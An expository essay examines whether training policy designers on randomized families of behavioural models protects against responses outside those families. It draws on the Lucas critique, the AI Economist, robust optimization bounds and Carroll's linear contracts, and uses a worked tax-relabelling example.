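# Whether training on families of behavioural models protects a policy from new kinds of human response

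## The Lucas critique and policies trained on simulated people

Economists and computer scientists can design public policies by testing them on simulated people. This lets them try out a thousand tax codes, which no government could do with its citizens. An algorithm, called the policy designer, proposes a tax schedule, a subsidy rule or some other mechanism, the simulated people respond, and the algorithm keeps whatever raises its score. In recent work the policy designer is often a reinforcement learner, a program that improves by trial and reward. A behavioural model is the rule or optimization problem that determines how the simulated people respond.

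A policy that suits the simulated people may fail with real ones because real people notice the policy and change what they do. One remedy is to train the policy on a model family, a set of behavioural models that usually share one form and differ in parameters such as risk aversion, rationality or the elasticity of labour supply (how strongly working hours react to pay). Drawing those parameters afresh during training is called parameter randomization. Roboticists call it domain randomization, and they train controllers on many randomly altered simulators so that the controllers will cope with the real machine. This could easily help if real people turn out a little more cautious than the designer supposed, but it is much harder to see how it could help if they do something that no member of the family does, such as passing off wages as capital gains or ceasing to believe what the government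 announces. Economists encountered the core of this problem in the 1970s.

### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s large statistical models of whole economies had become good at forecasting the next few quarters, and economists used the same models to compare policies. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper of 1976, accepted the forecasting record and rejected the comparisons. The models he had in mind have the form

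y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y describes the economy, x the policy and ε random shocks, and θ is a list of numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To evaluate a policy, the economist feeds a new path of x into F and reads off y. That works only if θ stays where it was. But θ sums up the decisions of households and firms, those decisions depend on what households and firms expect, and what they expect depends on the policy. A different policy therefore brings a different θ. Lucas concluded that comparisons of policy rules made with such models were invalid however well the models had forecast. Forecasting the next quarter under the old policy hardly tests the assumption.

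Lucas's example of the investment tax credit suggests how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how far such a credit raises firms' spending on equipment, treating every change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to expect it to end soon, so that they buy now. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, Lucas calculated that a credit that comes often but never stays moves the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year, the ratio is about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought that a better treatment of delays would probably lower the second ratio somewhat. The calculations differ only in how long firms expect the credit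 to last, since the firms' technology and interest in profit are the same throughout.

### The argument in three equations

Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, give a standard version of the critique that fits on three lines. With the letters changed, it runs:

y(t+1) = g · E[x(t+1)] + noise

x(t) = k · x(t−1) + noise

y(t+1) = h · x(t) + noise, with h = k · g

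In this example, x is a subsidy and y is private investment. The first line describes investors, who invest in proportion g to the subsidy they expect next period. The second describes the government, whose subsidy carries over from one period to the next in proportion k. Investors who know k will forecast next period's subsidy as k · x(t), and substituting that forecast into the first line gives the third. An economist with only past records of subsidies and investment can estimate h and will find that it fits well. But the estimate alone does not show that h combines g, which describes investors, with k, which describes the government.

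Suppose g is 0.5 and k is 0.8, so h is 0.4. The government then makes its subsidies short-lived, and k drops to 0.2. Investors who know this expect little of today's subsidy to last, so h falls to 0.1. An economist who still uses 0.4 predicts four times the actual response.

A cautious designer might try to guard against this with a family of models. If the designer draws h at random from 0.3 to 0.5, a quarter of the estimate on either side, the family leaves out the true response of 0.1. Suppose instead that the designer draws g from 0.4 to 0.6 and works out what investors will expect under each policy. At k = 0.2 the predicted responses then run from 0.08 to 0.12, which includes the true one. At the old k of 0.8, the draws of g give responses from 0.32 to 0.48. Both families are therefore consistent with the historical 0.4, and the designer could not have used past data to choose between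 them.

Alternatively, investors who have heard such announcements before may disbelieve this one and still expect k = 0.8. Then h stays at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the family that recomputes expectations also fails.

| Situation | True h | Family that varies h | Family that varies g and recomputes expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, k = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5: covers it | 0.32 to 0.48: covers it |
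| New policy, k = 0.2, investors believe it | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5: misses it | 0.08 to 0.12: covers it |
| New policy, k = 0.2, investors still expect 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5: covers it | 0.08 to 0.12: misses it |

The cruder family is right in the last row, but only by luck, since it contains no beliefs at all.

Disbelief of this sort, or plain inattention, is plausible. Lucas limited his remedy to policy changes that the public discusses and understands. If the government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people learn of it gradually, and he thought statistical methods could not predict their behaviour in the meantime. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that after a modest enough intervention the public may take a long time to learn that policy has changed, in which case the old estimates remain usable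 for a while. Marcellino and Salmon argue that sufficiently robust private decision rules would defeat the critique altogether. They also point out that people who respond to each value of the policy as it occurs, without forming a view of the rule behind it, have no reason to change their own rule. The true h might therefore stay at 0.4 for some time and then fall towards 0.1, at a pace that depends on how investors learn and that the three equations don't specify.

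### Fixed rules, re-optimization and structural responses

The example contains three cases, and it is hard to judge any claim about simulated people without knowing which of them the simulator includes.

A fixed behavioural rule determines how people react to their circumstances, and no policy alters it. The coefficient h is such a rule, and the simulated households in *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) also follow fixed rules. Mi and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the spending and working hours that American households reported to the Consumer Expenditure Survey between 2014 and 2018, and then froze the networks. A language model proposed taxes, ran the proposals through the simulated economy and picked one. By 2025 simulated GDP was 8.89 per cent higher than when the language model chose without the simulator. The simulated households do respond to policy,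 since lower taxes leave them with more income and they work longer hours. But the networks learned the mapping from circumstances to hours from behaviour under the policies of the survey years, and it would stay the same under any tax the language model proposed. Mi and colleagues restate Lucas's warning when they review earlier models, and they caution that their policy comparisons do not identify causal effects in the real world. The GDP gain measures how well the language model used the simulator and does not show how Americans would respond to the chosen taxes.

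Randomizing a fixed rule does not make it account for how people adapt to policy. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed that θ follows a random walk, in which each period's value is the last one plus a shock. Their method forecast well over short horizons. Lucas thought it fairly described what practising forecasters did, but he suspected that the drift came partly from people adapting to changing conditions, including policy. For long-run comparisons, he wrote, "ignoring the systematic sources of drift will lead to large, unpredictable errors". The draws of h between 0.3 and 0.5 have the same fault, because they scatter around the old value while the policy moves the true value in a particular direction.

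Lucas instead proposed a fixed model in which people re-optimize when policy changes. He wrote policy as a rule with parameters λ and made θ a function of them, θ(λ), so the economist has to estimate a function instead of a number. In the example, λ is k, θ is h, and the function is h = k · g. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to apply this idea to existing forecasting models, including a version of the St. Louis Federal Reserve's. The method assumes that people form expectations rationally and lets those expectations adjust to each policy for money growth. People in such a model have fixed aims, a fixed way of forming beliefs and a fixed action set (the list of everything they can do). Within those limits, they choose their best response to any policy.

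A structural response is one that no parameter setting in the family describes. People find an action that the model does not include, form beliefs in a way it does not allow, or start to want something else. A common example is an avoidance channel, an action that lets people escape the burden of a policy without changing their behaviour in the way the policy was meant to produce. If a tax on large engines is meant to make people buy small ones, an importer who avoids it by getting a large engine classified as farm machinery has found an avoidance channel.

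Whether a response counts as structural depends on the family. For a designer who varies only g, the disbelieving investors are a structural response, and drawing g from a wider range would not cover them. Investors with g = 2 would match the disbelievers' response of 0.4 at k = 0.2, but they respond by 2k, so their response changes with the government's choice of k, while the disbelievers' response stays at 0.4. The wider range therefore gives the right response at one policy and the wrong one at all the others, and the designer needs to compare policies. Adding a separate parameter for the k that investors *believe*, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, would bring disbelief into the family. Somebody has to think of that parameter first, though, and some responses will always fall outside the family. For example, if investors extrapolate the latest change in the subsidy, investment depends on x(t−1)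 as well as on x(t), and no combination of g and a believed k reproduces that.

Economists also use the word "structural" in nearly the opposite sense, for the parts of a model that policy does not change. Marcellino and Salmon report that economists often call the first two equations the structural form and the third the reduced form. In this usage, g is a structural parameter. A structural model in the economists' sense is therefore built to handle re-optimization, but a structural response in the sense used here can make such a model fail.

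### Taxpayers and planners that learn together

Reinforcement learning can produce re-optimization without solving equations for it. In the first approach to policy design listed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the planner and citizens both learn in a shared environment. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to income tax in *The AI Economist*.

Their main simulator, Gather-Trade-Build, is a small grid world in which four or ten workers move about, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Workers differ in how much a house earns them. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of every year the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of several fixed income brackets, and the simulator shares the revenue equally among the workers. Each worker's utility is

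u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L

where C is the worker's money, L the labour done so far, and η sets how quickly additional money loses its value to the worker.

Training runs on two levels. On the inner level, each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most utility under the taxes it observes. On the outer level, the planner, another network, learns which tax rates bring the most social welfare, for instance the product of equality and productivity, given how the workers behave. A change in taxes alters which actions benefit the workers most, and their new behaviour in turn alters which tax rates are best. Zheng and colleagues found this joint process highly unstable and steadied it by introducing its parts in stages. They start with a small utility penalty for work, because untrained workers who lose utility whenever they work may stop learning.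 They raise the penalty gradually and then phase in taxes. The first taxes are close to random, so that the workers learn to respond to a wide range of rates before the planner begins to optimize fully.

In a simpler economy with a single decision, the method found roughly the tax schedule that is optimal under Emmanuel Saez's formula from economic theory. In the four-worker version of Gather-Trade-Build, where the formula's assumptions fail, the learned taxes scored about 12 per cent higher than the formula's taxes on equality times productivity and 8 per cent higher on a utilitarian measure of welfare.

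Zheng and colleagues list among the framework's advantages that it "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its actors are designed to adapt together with the policy. The journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), kept the claim. It is sound as a contrast with models in which people follow fixed rules, since these workers look for a new best reply when the tax rates change. In terms of the example, the loop recomputes h for every k. But it does so for workers with one form of utility and one list of actions, who can see the tax rates and so have no reason to disbelieve them. The workers do discover some tricks within that list, such as shifting income from one tax year to another. However, Zheng and colleagues state that workers in the simulation cannot hide income from the planner, which rules out perhaps the most familiar avoidance channel. The claim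 therefore covers re-optimization but gives no reason for confidence about structural responses. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that their taxes are fit for use. The 2021 version calls for policies that withstand the gap between simulation and reality, and the 2022 version warns that the conclusions are not meant for the real world, but the sentence about Lucas is easily quoted without those warnings.

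Later papers vary in how carefully they make this claim. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) recasts the two-level loop as a game between a leader and followers, with the AI Economist as a special case. It claims only that making behaviour depend on the observed policy "helps mitigate" the critique. That wording seems better, because in the paper's own tax experiment a household can respond to the government only by changing the share of its resources it saves and the hours it works. *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models to simulate taxpayers, says that periodic votes between rival planners mitigate the critique because they let the rules evolve with the economy. Voting does give citizens a political response that most simulators lack, but it does not show how they would work around a tax while it is in force.

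### What parameter randomization adds

The workers in the AI Economist re-optimize, but the planner still learns to tax only one kind of worker. If real people value additional money less than the formula for u implies, they will cut their hours sooner when taxes rise, and the planner will have learned the wrong rates. Parameter randomization addresses this by drawing η from a range at the start of each training episode. The workers find their best reply for that η, and the planner looks for the tax schedule with the highest average welfare over all the draws. (Some designers score a policy by its worst draw instead.) Designers can also randomize other preferences. Mi and colleagues list the discount rate, risk aversion and the elasticity of labour supply among the quantities an economist has to set in their household model.

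Zheng and colleagues used random taxes early in training so that the workers would learn to respond to many planners, whereas randomizing the workers' parameters teaches the planner to govern many kinds of worker. Combining the two corresponds to the better family in the example, which draws g from 0.4 to 0.6 and recomputes expectations for every k. That family protects against a wrong guess about g, but it did not help when investors stopped believing the government.

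If a simulator has no action for hiding income, workers cannot hide it under any value of η, so the planner never encounters that response in training. Randomizing η could protect against it only indirectly. A tax that does tolerably well with many kinds of worker may depend less on any one detail of their behaviour, so its performance may fall less when they do something new. It is equally possible that the planner settles on a tax that is safe for every η in the range but fails as soon as someone finds a way to relabel income. Does training on a family of models produce the first result often enough to rely on, or does it only prepare the planner for differences between people that the designer had already thought of?

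## What a guarantee over a family of models covers

Training against a family of models can put a floor under a policy's results. Let V(p, m) be the payoff, such as tax revenue or social welfare, when policy p meets people who behave as model m describes, and let F be the family. The floor for p is its lowest payoff in the family:

G(p) = min V(p, m) over all m in F

The worst-case (maxmin) policy is the one with the highest G(p), where G(p) is the minimum of the payoff V(p, m) over all models m in F. If real people behave like some model m* in F, then V(p, m*) is guaranteed to be at least G(p). If m* lies outside F, the policy may do better than G(p) or much worse, and more training on F won't reveal which.

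Robust optimization, the study of decisions that must hold up when some of the inputs are unknown, builds this condition into its definitions. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes the aim as a solution that is feasible for every value of the unknown inputs within a given set. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) state the guarantee on the condition that the true parameter lies in the set, and they call the worst-case cost at greater distances "uncontrolled". Statistics can sometimes support that condition. If the unknown is an average and the data are independent draws from the same source, the designer can calculate how likely the true value is to fall outside a given margin. An economist can put a similar margin around an elasticity, but it covers only sampling error and assumes that the model has the right form, so it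 can't be used to calculate how likely taxpayers are to find a new scheme.

Enlarging the family makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it also lowers the floor. Chamberlain (2001), in *Minimax Estimation and Forecasting in a Stationary Autoregression Model*, states this in terms of losses. He considers an investor who has to choose a rule for dividing money between two assets without knowing which probability distribution generates the returns. The minimax loss over a set S of distributions is the smallest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve. If S* is a larger set that contains S, then

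minimax loss over S ≤ minimax loss over S*

because every distribution in S is also in S*, so no rule's worst case can improve when the set grows. In terms of payoffs, the best floor over a family is an upper limit on the best floor over any larger family. The floor that a designer reports from a narrow family is therefore the most flattering figure available.

Chamberlain also gives an upper bound on the best achievable worst-case loss over S*, which the designer finds by fixing one rule and computing its largest loss over S*. This is often feasible when finding the best rule for S* is not. He tries it on the problem of estimating, from a short series, how strongly each observation depends on the last, measured as a number between 0 and 1. The best rule for a grid of 100 possible values has a worst-case error of 0.169 on the grid and 0.171 over the entire interval. The guarantee therefore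 weakens only slightly when it is extended to the infinitely many values that the grid left out. But all of these lie between, or just beyond, values on the grid, and none of them represents a different kind of process.

### Averages and zero probabilities

Parameter randomization usually maximizes an average instead of a minimum. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analysed this version for robots in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. Their simulated environments differed in unknown quantities such as friction. They assumed that these environments included the real one and that training found the policy with the highest average value across them. They then measured how far the trained policy's value in the real environment fell below that of the best possible policy.

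A lemma in their proof shows where the protection comes from. Suppose there is some policy whose gap is at most C in every environment, so its average gap is at most C too. The trained policy has the highest average value, so its average gap is no larger. Gaps are never negative, so if the draws give the real environment a probability of ν, the gap there multiplied by ν cannot exceed C. Hence

gap in the real environment ≤ C / ν

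With 100 equally likely environments, the bound is 100 times C. The bound weakens as ν shrinks, and at ν = 0 there is none, because an environment that never comes up doesn't affect the average. A policy can fail completely there without lowering its score.

Chen and colleagues show that memory matters a great deal, because a policy that remembers what has happened can work out which environment it is in and adjust. For a finite family, the gap for such a policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the worst possible gap grows in proportion to the number of steps. But this kind of learning only chooses among the members of the family. Under Bayes's rule, a model's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a measure of how well it predicted the data, so a model outside the family, which starts with a probability of zero, stays at zero whatever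 the data are.

### A tax that people can avoid by relabelling income

For example, Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, use a simple model in which people who face a tax rate t report an income of (1 − t)^e, as a fraction of what they would report with no tax. The elasticity e measures how strongly they react to the tax. Revenue is t(1 − t)^e, which is highest at t = 1/(1 + e). Saez and colleagues place e = 0.5 in the middle to upper range of published estimates, so a designer who draws e from 0.1 to 0.5 has a reasonable family of models.

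At any given rate, a higher e means lower revenue, so the worst case is always e = 0.5. The worst-case policy is therefore the best policy for e = 0.5, which is a rate of 0.667 and guarantees revenue of 0.385. The other elasticities in the family don't affect the choice. Chamberlain found the same in one of his forecasting problems, where the least favourable distribution put all its weight on a single value at the edge of the range.

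Now suppose that people can relabel their income, for instance as capital gains, and that the government taxes relabelled income at 20 per cent. Relabelling uses up another 25 per cent of the income in fees and inconvenience. People who relabel therefore keep 55 per cent of their income instead of 1 − t, so everyone relabels once t exceeds 0.45. At t = 0.667 and e = 0.5, people now earn 0.742 instead of 0.577, because they keep more of each unit. But the government collects only 20 per cent of that income, so revenue drops to 0.148, well under half of the guaranteed 0.385. This happens even though e is still within the range on which the designer trained. A rate just under 0.45 would have raised 0.334.

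Chamberlain's two bounds also apply to the larger family, which contains taxpayers with and without the relabelling option. Its best floor is 0.334, which lies between the lower bound of 0.148, the worst-case result of the fixed rate of 0.667 in that family, and the upper bound of 0.385, the smaller family's floor.

Other ways of choosing a rate do no better in this example, since they all give rates far above 0.45. If all values of e between 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, a rate of about 0.78 raises the most revenue on average. A designer who minimizes regret, meaning the largest shortfall from what the best rate for the true e would have raised, sets about 0.81. Kurtz and van Parys warn that regret methods can give less protection in the worst case than trusting a single prediction. That happens here, since a designer who trusted the midpoint of e = 0.3 would choose 0.77.

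Adding relabelling to the family isn't always enough either. Suppose the averaging designer gives it a probability of 10 per cent. The expected loss from relabelling is then too small to justify a lower rate, and the designer still chooses 0.78. The probability has to reach about 37.5 per cent before a rate of 0.45 gives a higher average. A worst-case designer would switch to 0.45 as soon as the family included relabelling.

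A tax office might not learn from its mistake either, for example if it considers only values of the elasticity e from 0.1 to 0.5 and watches only total revenue. When it collects 0.148 at a rate of 0.667, that revenue would fit an elasticity of 1.37, which is outside its range. The closest value it allows is 0.5, for which the best rate is 0.667, so the office keeps the same rate and loses the same revenue again the next year.

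### Does the elasticity already include avoidance?

Martin Feldstein's argument, set out in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity* (Kopczuk, 2025), is a serious reply to examples of this kind. He argued that when taxable income falls by a dollar, the government loses the same revenue whether the taxpayer worked less or hired an accountant to avoid tax. An elasticity estimated from tax returns therefore includes all the avoidance taxpayers were using at the time, and nobody has to list the methods. If this argument were complete, a family that varies only the elasticity, e, would protect against many actions the designer never thought of.

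Training on a family of models protects against some new responses, but it relies on avoidance that already shows up in the tax returns. In the example, if past rates were all below 0.45, nobody relabelled income, so the returns contain no trace of relabelling. Saez and colleagues point out that the elasticity e depends on how broadly the law defines taxable income and how strictly the government enforces it, so e is not a fixed trait of taxpayers and can change when the law does.

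A further problem arises when the missing income is taxed elsewhere. Kopczuk writes total revenue as t · I(t) + O(t), where I is taxable income and O is everything else that the same person pays. When people can move income between tax bases, the response of I alone does not determine revenue. A designer who looks only at I can therefore set the rate too low as well as too high. For a top tax bracket with e = 0.5, Saez and colleagues calculate that revenue peaks at a rate of 55.6 per cent. If half of the income that leaves the bracket is then taxed elsewhere at 30 per cent, the revenue-maximising rate rises to 62.2 per cent. Relabelling does more damage in the example because everybody does it at once and the other rate is so much lower.

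### Protection by accident and what it costs

A wider range of elasticities can protect against relabelling even if the designer doesn't know that relabelling is possible. If the family includes elasticities up to e = 1.23, the worst-case policy is a rate of 0.448, nobody relabels, and revenue at e = 0.5 is 0.333. If the family only goes up to e = 1.22, the rate is 0.4505, which is just above the threshold for relabelling, and revenue is 0.148. The designer would have no basis in data or reasoning for choosing between these two families.

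A range this wide wouldn't be absurd. Saez and colleagues get an elasticity of 1.36 by comparing the income share of the top 1 per cent in 1986 and 1988, before and after a major American tax reform. But they show that such estimates depend heavily on the reform and the years chosen, and comparing 1991 with 1994 gives a negative one.

If e is really 0.1 and people have no way to relabel income, the cautious rate of just under 0.45 raises 0.424, while the original 0.667 would have raised 0.597. The government loses 29 per cent of the revenue it could have raised by guarding against a response that isn't possible. It also can't know how much caution is enough. If relabelling costs only 5 per cent of income, people start relabelling at t = 0.25, and the family would have to include e = 3 to bring the rate down that far.

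| How the designer chooses | Rate | e = 0.1, no relabelling | e = 0.5, no relabelling | e = 0.5, relabelling costs 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case, e from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.597 | 0.385 | 0.148 |
| Best average, e from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.670 | 0.366 | 0.148 |
| Smallest regret, e from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.686 | 0.353 | 0.148 |
| Best worst case, e from 0.1 to 1.23 | 0.448 | 0.423 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
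| Best worst case, e from 0.1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

Even when the wider family works, it treats a loophole as a strong dislike of work, and the two call for different remedies. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* separates the response of labour supply from that of avoidance and argues that only the first is a real limit on top tax rates. Governments should reduce avoidance directly, through enforcement and by taxing different forms of income alike. In the example, raising the tax on relabelled income from 20 to 42 per cent would leave a relabeller with 33 per cent, slightly less than the 33.3 per cent that an honest taxpayer keeps at t = 0.667. Nobody would relabel, and revenue would return to 0.385, more than the 0.334 available from cutting the main rate. A designer can use this remedy only if they know that people can relabel income.

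### When protection carries over

Besides caution, a guarantee can hold outside the family because new behaviour affects the payoff in the same way as behaviour within it. Suppose the government taxes relabelled income at 45 per cent, relabelling costs 10 per cent, and e is 0.1. At t = 0.667 everyone relabels, which no member of the original family does, and revenue is 0.415. The floor of 0.385 holds because these people yield the same revenue as ordinary taxpayers with an elasticity of about 0.43. For the floor to hold, this match is needed only at the rate the designer chose. To show that 0.667 is still the best rate, the designer would need the new taxpayers to resemble some family member at every other rate too.

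Protection can also carry over if the payoff changes gradually as people become less like the family. Suppose that there is a way to measure the distance d between two models, and that moving a distance d away from any member of the family lowers the payoff of policy p by at most L · d. Then

V(p, m*) ≥ G(p) − L · d

where d is the distance from m* to the nearest member. The floor slopes down outside the family instead of disappearing. Chen and colleagues need a condition like this even inside the family when it is infinite, because the chance of drawing exactly the right friction coefficient is zero. They assume that the draws sometimes land near the real environment and that the trained policy's value changes little between neighbours. Without that assumption, they show, the gap can be of the same order as the whole length of the task, which is as bad as it gets.

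Some methods build the slope into the optimization. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) criticizes ordinary robust solutions for ignoring everything outside the chosen set, and describes an alternative that allows a constraint to be violated by an amount proportional to the distance from that set. Kurtz and van Parys keep a decision close to the best robust decision at each possible distance, so the designer doesn't have to pick a distance in advance. These methods help if the designer has misjudged the size of the error, but they still require an outer set of everything that could happen and a measure of distance on it. Kurtz and van Parys also don't claim that their bound will be small, because some problems have no decision that does well at every distance.

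### Why a new action tends to break smoothness

Changes in a parameter usually satisfy the smoothness condition. At t = 0.667, an increase in e from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers revenue from 0.385 to 0.381. A new action can change revenue much more abruptly. At the same rate and e = 0.5, relabelling isn't worthwhile if it costs 47 per cent of income, and revenue is 0.385. If the cost falls to 46 per cent, everyone relabels and revenue drops to 0.117. A change of one percentage point in an accountant's fee therefore costs the government 70 per cent of its revenue, which is too large a drop for any reasonable L.

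The drop occurs because the taxpayer and the government have different things at stake. At the threshold, the taxpayer keeps a third of each unit of income whether or not they report honestly, so they are indifferent. The government gets two thirds if they report honestly and a fifth if they don't, with the difference going on fees. People switch as soon as switching is slightly better for them, regardless of how much it harms the designer.

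Optimization makes this worse, because the best policy often leaves people close to choosing differently. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with Misspecified Models*, study a seller who designs a menu of products and prices using a slightly wrong model of buyers' preferences. When the best menu leaves buyers close to choosing a very different item from the one meant for them, a tiny error can cause a large loss that doesn't vanish as the error shrinks. They propose that the seller adjust the prices to share a fixed proportion of the profit with the buyer. The loss is then bounded and vanishes smoothly as the model approaches the truth.

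A tax designer could do something similar. One who knows about relabelling and believes that it costs 25 per cent will set the rate just under 0.45. If the true cost is 24 per cent, everyone relabels and revenue falls from 0.334 to 0.150. A rate of 0.42 would raise slightly less, 0.320, but would prevent relabelling at any cost down to 22 per cent. The designer can leave this margin only if they know roughly where the threshold is. Checking a policy against sets of approximate equilibria, in which people may choose any reply that is nearly their best, has the same limitation, because it covers relabelling only if the model includes it among the possible replies.

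The example exaggerates how suddenly revenue falls, because it gives everyone the same cost of relabelling. Saez and colleagues note that businesses face different fixed costs of switching to another legal form, which makes the total response to tax rates smooth. If the costs of relabelling are spread evenly over a range 40 percentage points wide that includes the threshold, a fall of one point in everyone's costs leads another 2.5 per cent of taxpayers to relabel and lowers revenue by only about 0.007. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on a sudden collapse, but how far it helps depends on where the costs lie. If they run from 5 to 45 per cent, with the same average of 25, everyone still relabels at t = 0.667 and revenue is 0.147, almost exactly as before. The spread also removes the safe rate, because at t = 0.45 half of the taxpayers already relabel and revenue is 0.247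 instead of 0.334. Costs may also become similar again if one firm sells the same scheme to everybody at the same price.

A family of models that included every conceivable response would include people relabelling their income, at no cost, as something the government doesn't tax. If they did that, no tax rate would raise any revenue, so the highest revenue any rate could guarantee would be zero, and the worst-case criterion would give no reason to prefer one rate to another. Any useful guarantee therefore has to exclude some responses, and theories of contracts for unknown actions are attempts to do this without listing what people can do.

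## Theories that allow for unlisted actions and beliefs

A designer doesn't have to list people's actions if every action that benefits them also benefits the designer. Carroll (2015) developed this idea in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* for a principal who pays an agent to produce something. The principal knows some of the actions the agent can take. There may be others, but she doesn't know what they are or how likely they are, so she judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could give her. Each action has a nonnegative cost to the agent and leads to a probability distribution over output. The principal sees the output but not the action, and she can't pay the agent less than zero.

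### A guarantee against unknown actions

Suppose the principal pays the agent a share α of output. Let A be the best expected payoff (pay minus cost) that the agent can get from the known actions under this contract. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The agent can always fall back on a known action, so whatever the agent chooses has an expected payoff of at least A.
2. Costs are never negative, so the agent's expected pay is also at least A.
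3. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays out. Hence

expected profit ≥ A · (1 − α)/α

None of these steps describes the new actions, which is why the principal doesn't need to know anything about them.

For example, suppose that the only known action costs the agent 25 and has an expected output of 100. With a half share, the agent nets 50 − 25 = 25 from this action, so any action the agent prefers must have expected pay of at least 25. The principal keeps as much as she pays out, so she also gets at least 25. Her profit falls from 50 to this minimum if the agent switches to a new action that costs nothing and yields 50, which leaves the agent no worse off. A share of 0.4 would guarantee her only 22.5, and 0.6 only 23.3. In general, a known action with expected output y and cost c allows a guarantee of (√y − √c)², at a share of √(c/y).

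If the principal were certain that the agent had no other actions, she could offer a share of 0.25, which just covers the agent's cost, and keep 75. But A would then be zero and she would have no guarantee, because an agent who found a free way to produce even a little output would switch to it.

Carroll's main theorem is that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. A bonus for reaching a target shows how a nonlinear contract can do worse. Suppose the known action always yields exactly 100, and the principal pays 50 for any output of 60 or more. She earns 50 from the known action, as she would with the half share. But the agent may find a free action that yields 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. This action pays the agent slightly more than 25 on average, so the agent takes it, and the principal's expected profit drops to about 5.

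Free output may be unrealistic, but Carroll shows that a linear contract is still the best one if the principal knows a lower limit on the cost of any given expected output, and knowing such a limit can raise her guarantee. For instance, if an expected output of y can't cost less than y²/800, the half share guarantees 29.3 instead of 25. The theorem isn't guaranteed to hold if she considers only new actions that closely resemble the known ones.

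Carroll also thought that the principal should be able to improve her guarantee by choosing the contract at random, and later research confirmed that a lottery over two linear contracts can guarantee more than any one contract. In the example, she could offer a share of 0.4 with probability 0.4 and a share of 0.7 with probability 0.6, and let the agent see the result before acting, which would guarantee her 27. The most damaging new action under the smaller share is a free one that yields 37.5, but an agent with the larger share would ignore it because the known action pays him more. Pay is still proportional to output under both contracts, which is the feature that made the guarantee possible.

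### A proportional tax as a contract

A proportional tax is also a linear contract, in which the government takes a share t of income and the taxpayer keeps 1 − t. In the relabelling example, people with an elasticity of e report an income of (1 − t)^e. If this comes from weighing income against a cost of effort of the usual constant-elasticity form, their payoff is (1 − t)^(1+e)/(1 + e). Carroll's argument then guarantees the government revenue of

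t(1 − t)^e / (1 + e)

This guaranteed revenue is the revenue in the original model divided by 1 + e, so the same tax rate maximizes both. For e = 0.5, that rate is still 0.667, and the guaranteed revenue is 0.257 instead of 0.385. The lower figure allows for every way of earning money that the government doesn't know about, such as a job that pays less but takes hardly any effort.

Relabelling nevertheless brought revenue down to 0.148, well below the new floor, because the third step fails when people relabel income. At a rate of 0.667 the government should receive two units for every unit that the taxpayer keeps, but from a unit of relabelled income it receives 0.20 while the taxpayer keeps 0.55. If the government taxed income at the same rate under every label, relabelling would gain people nothing and the floor would hold. This is a stronger argument for taxing all forms of income alike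 than the earlier one, because it doesn't depend on knowing which forms people will invent. But it does depend on the government seeing the income, so people who hide theirs would still escape the tax.

### Why falsified output defeats the guarantee

The same weakness appears when an agent can fake output. Suppose the agent can spend 20 to make zero output look like 100. With a half share, the agent receives 50 and keeps 30, more than the 25 from honest work. The principal pays 50 and receives nothing. The first two steps of the argument still hold, since the agent does at least as well as before and receives at least 25 in pay. But pay now depends on measured output, while the principal's profit depends on true output.

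Carroll doesn't analyse falsified output, but he considers actions that the agent privately enjoys or benefits from, which have a negative cost. If the private benefit can't exceed 10, the best linear contract in the example has a share of 0.59 and guarantees 16.7. If the benefit can reach 75, which is all that the known action produces net of its cost, no contract guarantees anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable when the agent might steal all the output.

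The argument also requires the agent to judge new actions correctly. Carroll assumes that the principal and agent agree on the risks of any given action, although the principal doesn't know which actions exist. An agent who wrongly expects a free action to yield 60 will prefer it to the known one, and if it yields 10, the principal gets only 5. Carroll's result therefore covers new actions, including ones no simulator contains, but not new mistakes or new aims.

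### Ambiguity and misspecification

A designer who can't tie payoffs together has to rely on models of how people respond, and all of those models may be wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where one model in a set is certainly right but the designer doesn't know which, from misspecification, where none of them is right.

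*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who bets on black doesn't know the odds but can list the 61 possible mixtures and be sure that one is correct. A tax designer can't make such a list of taxpayers' possible responses.

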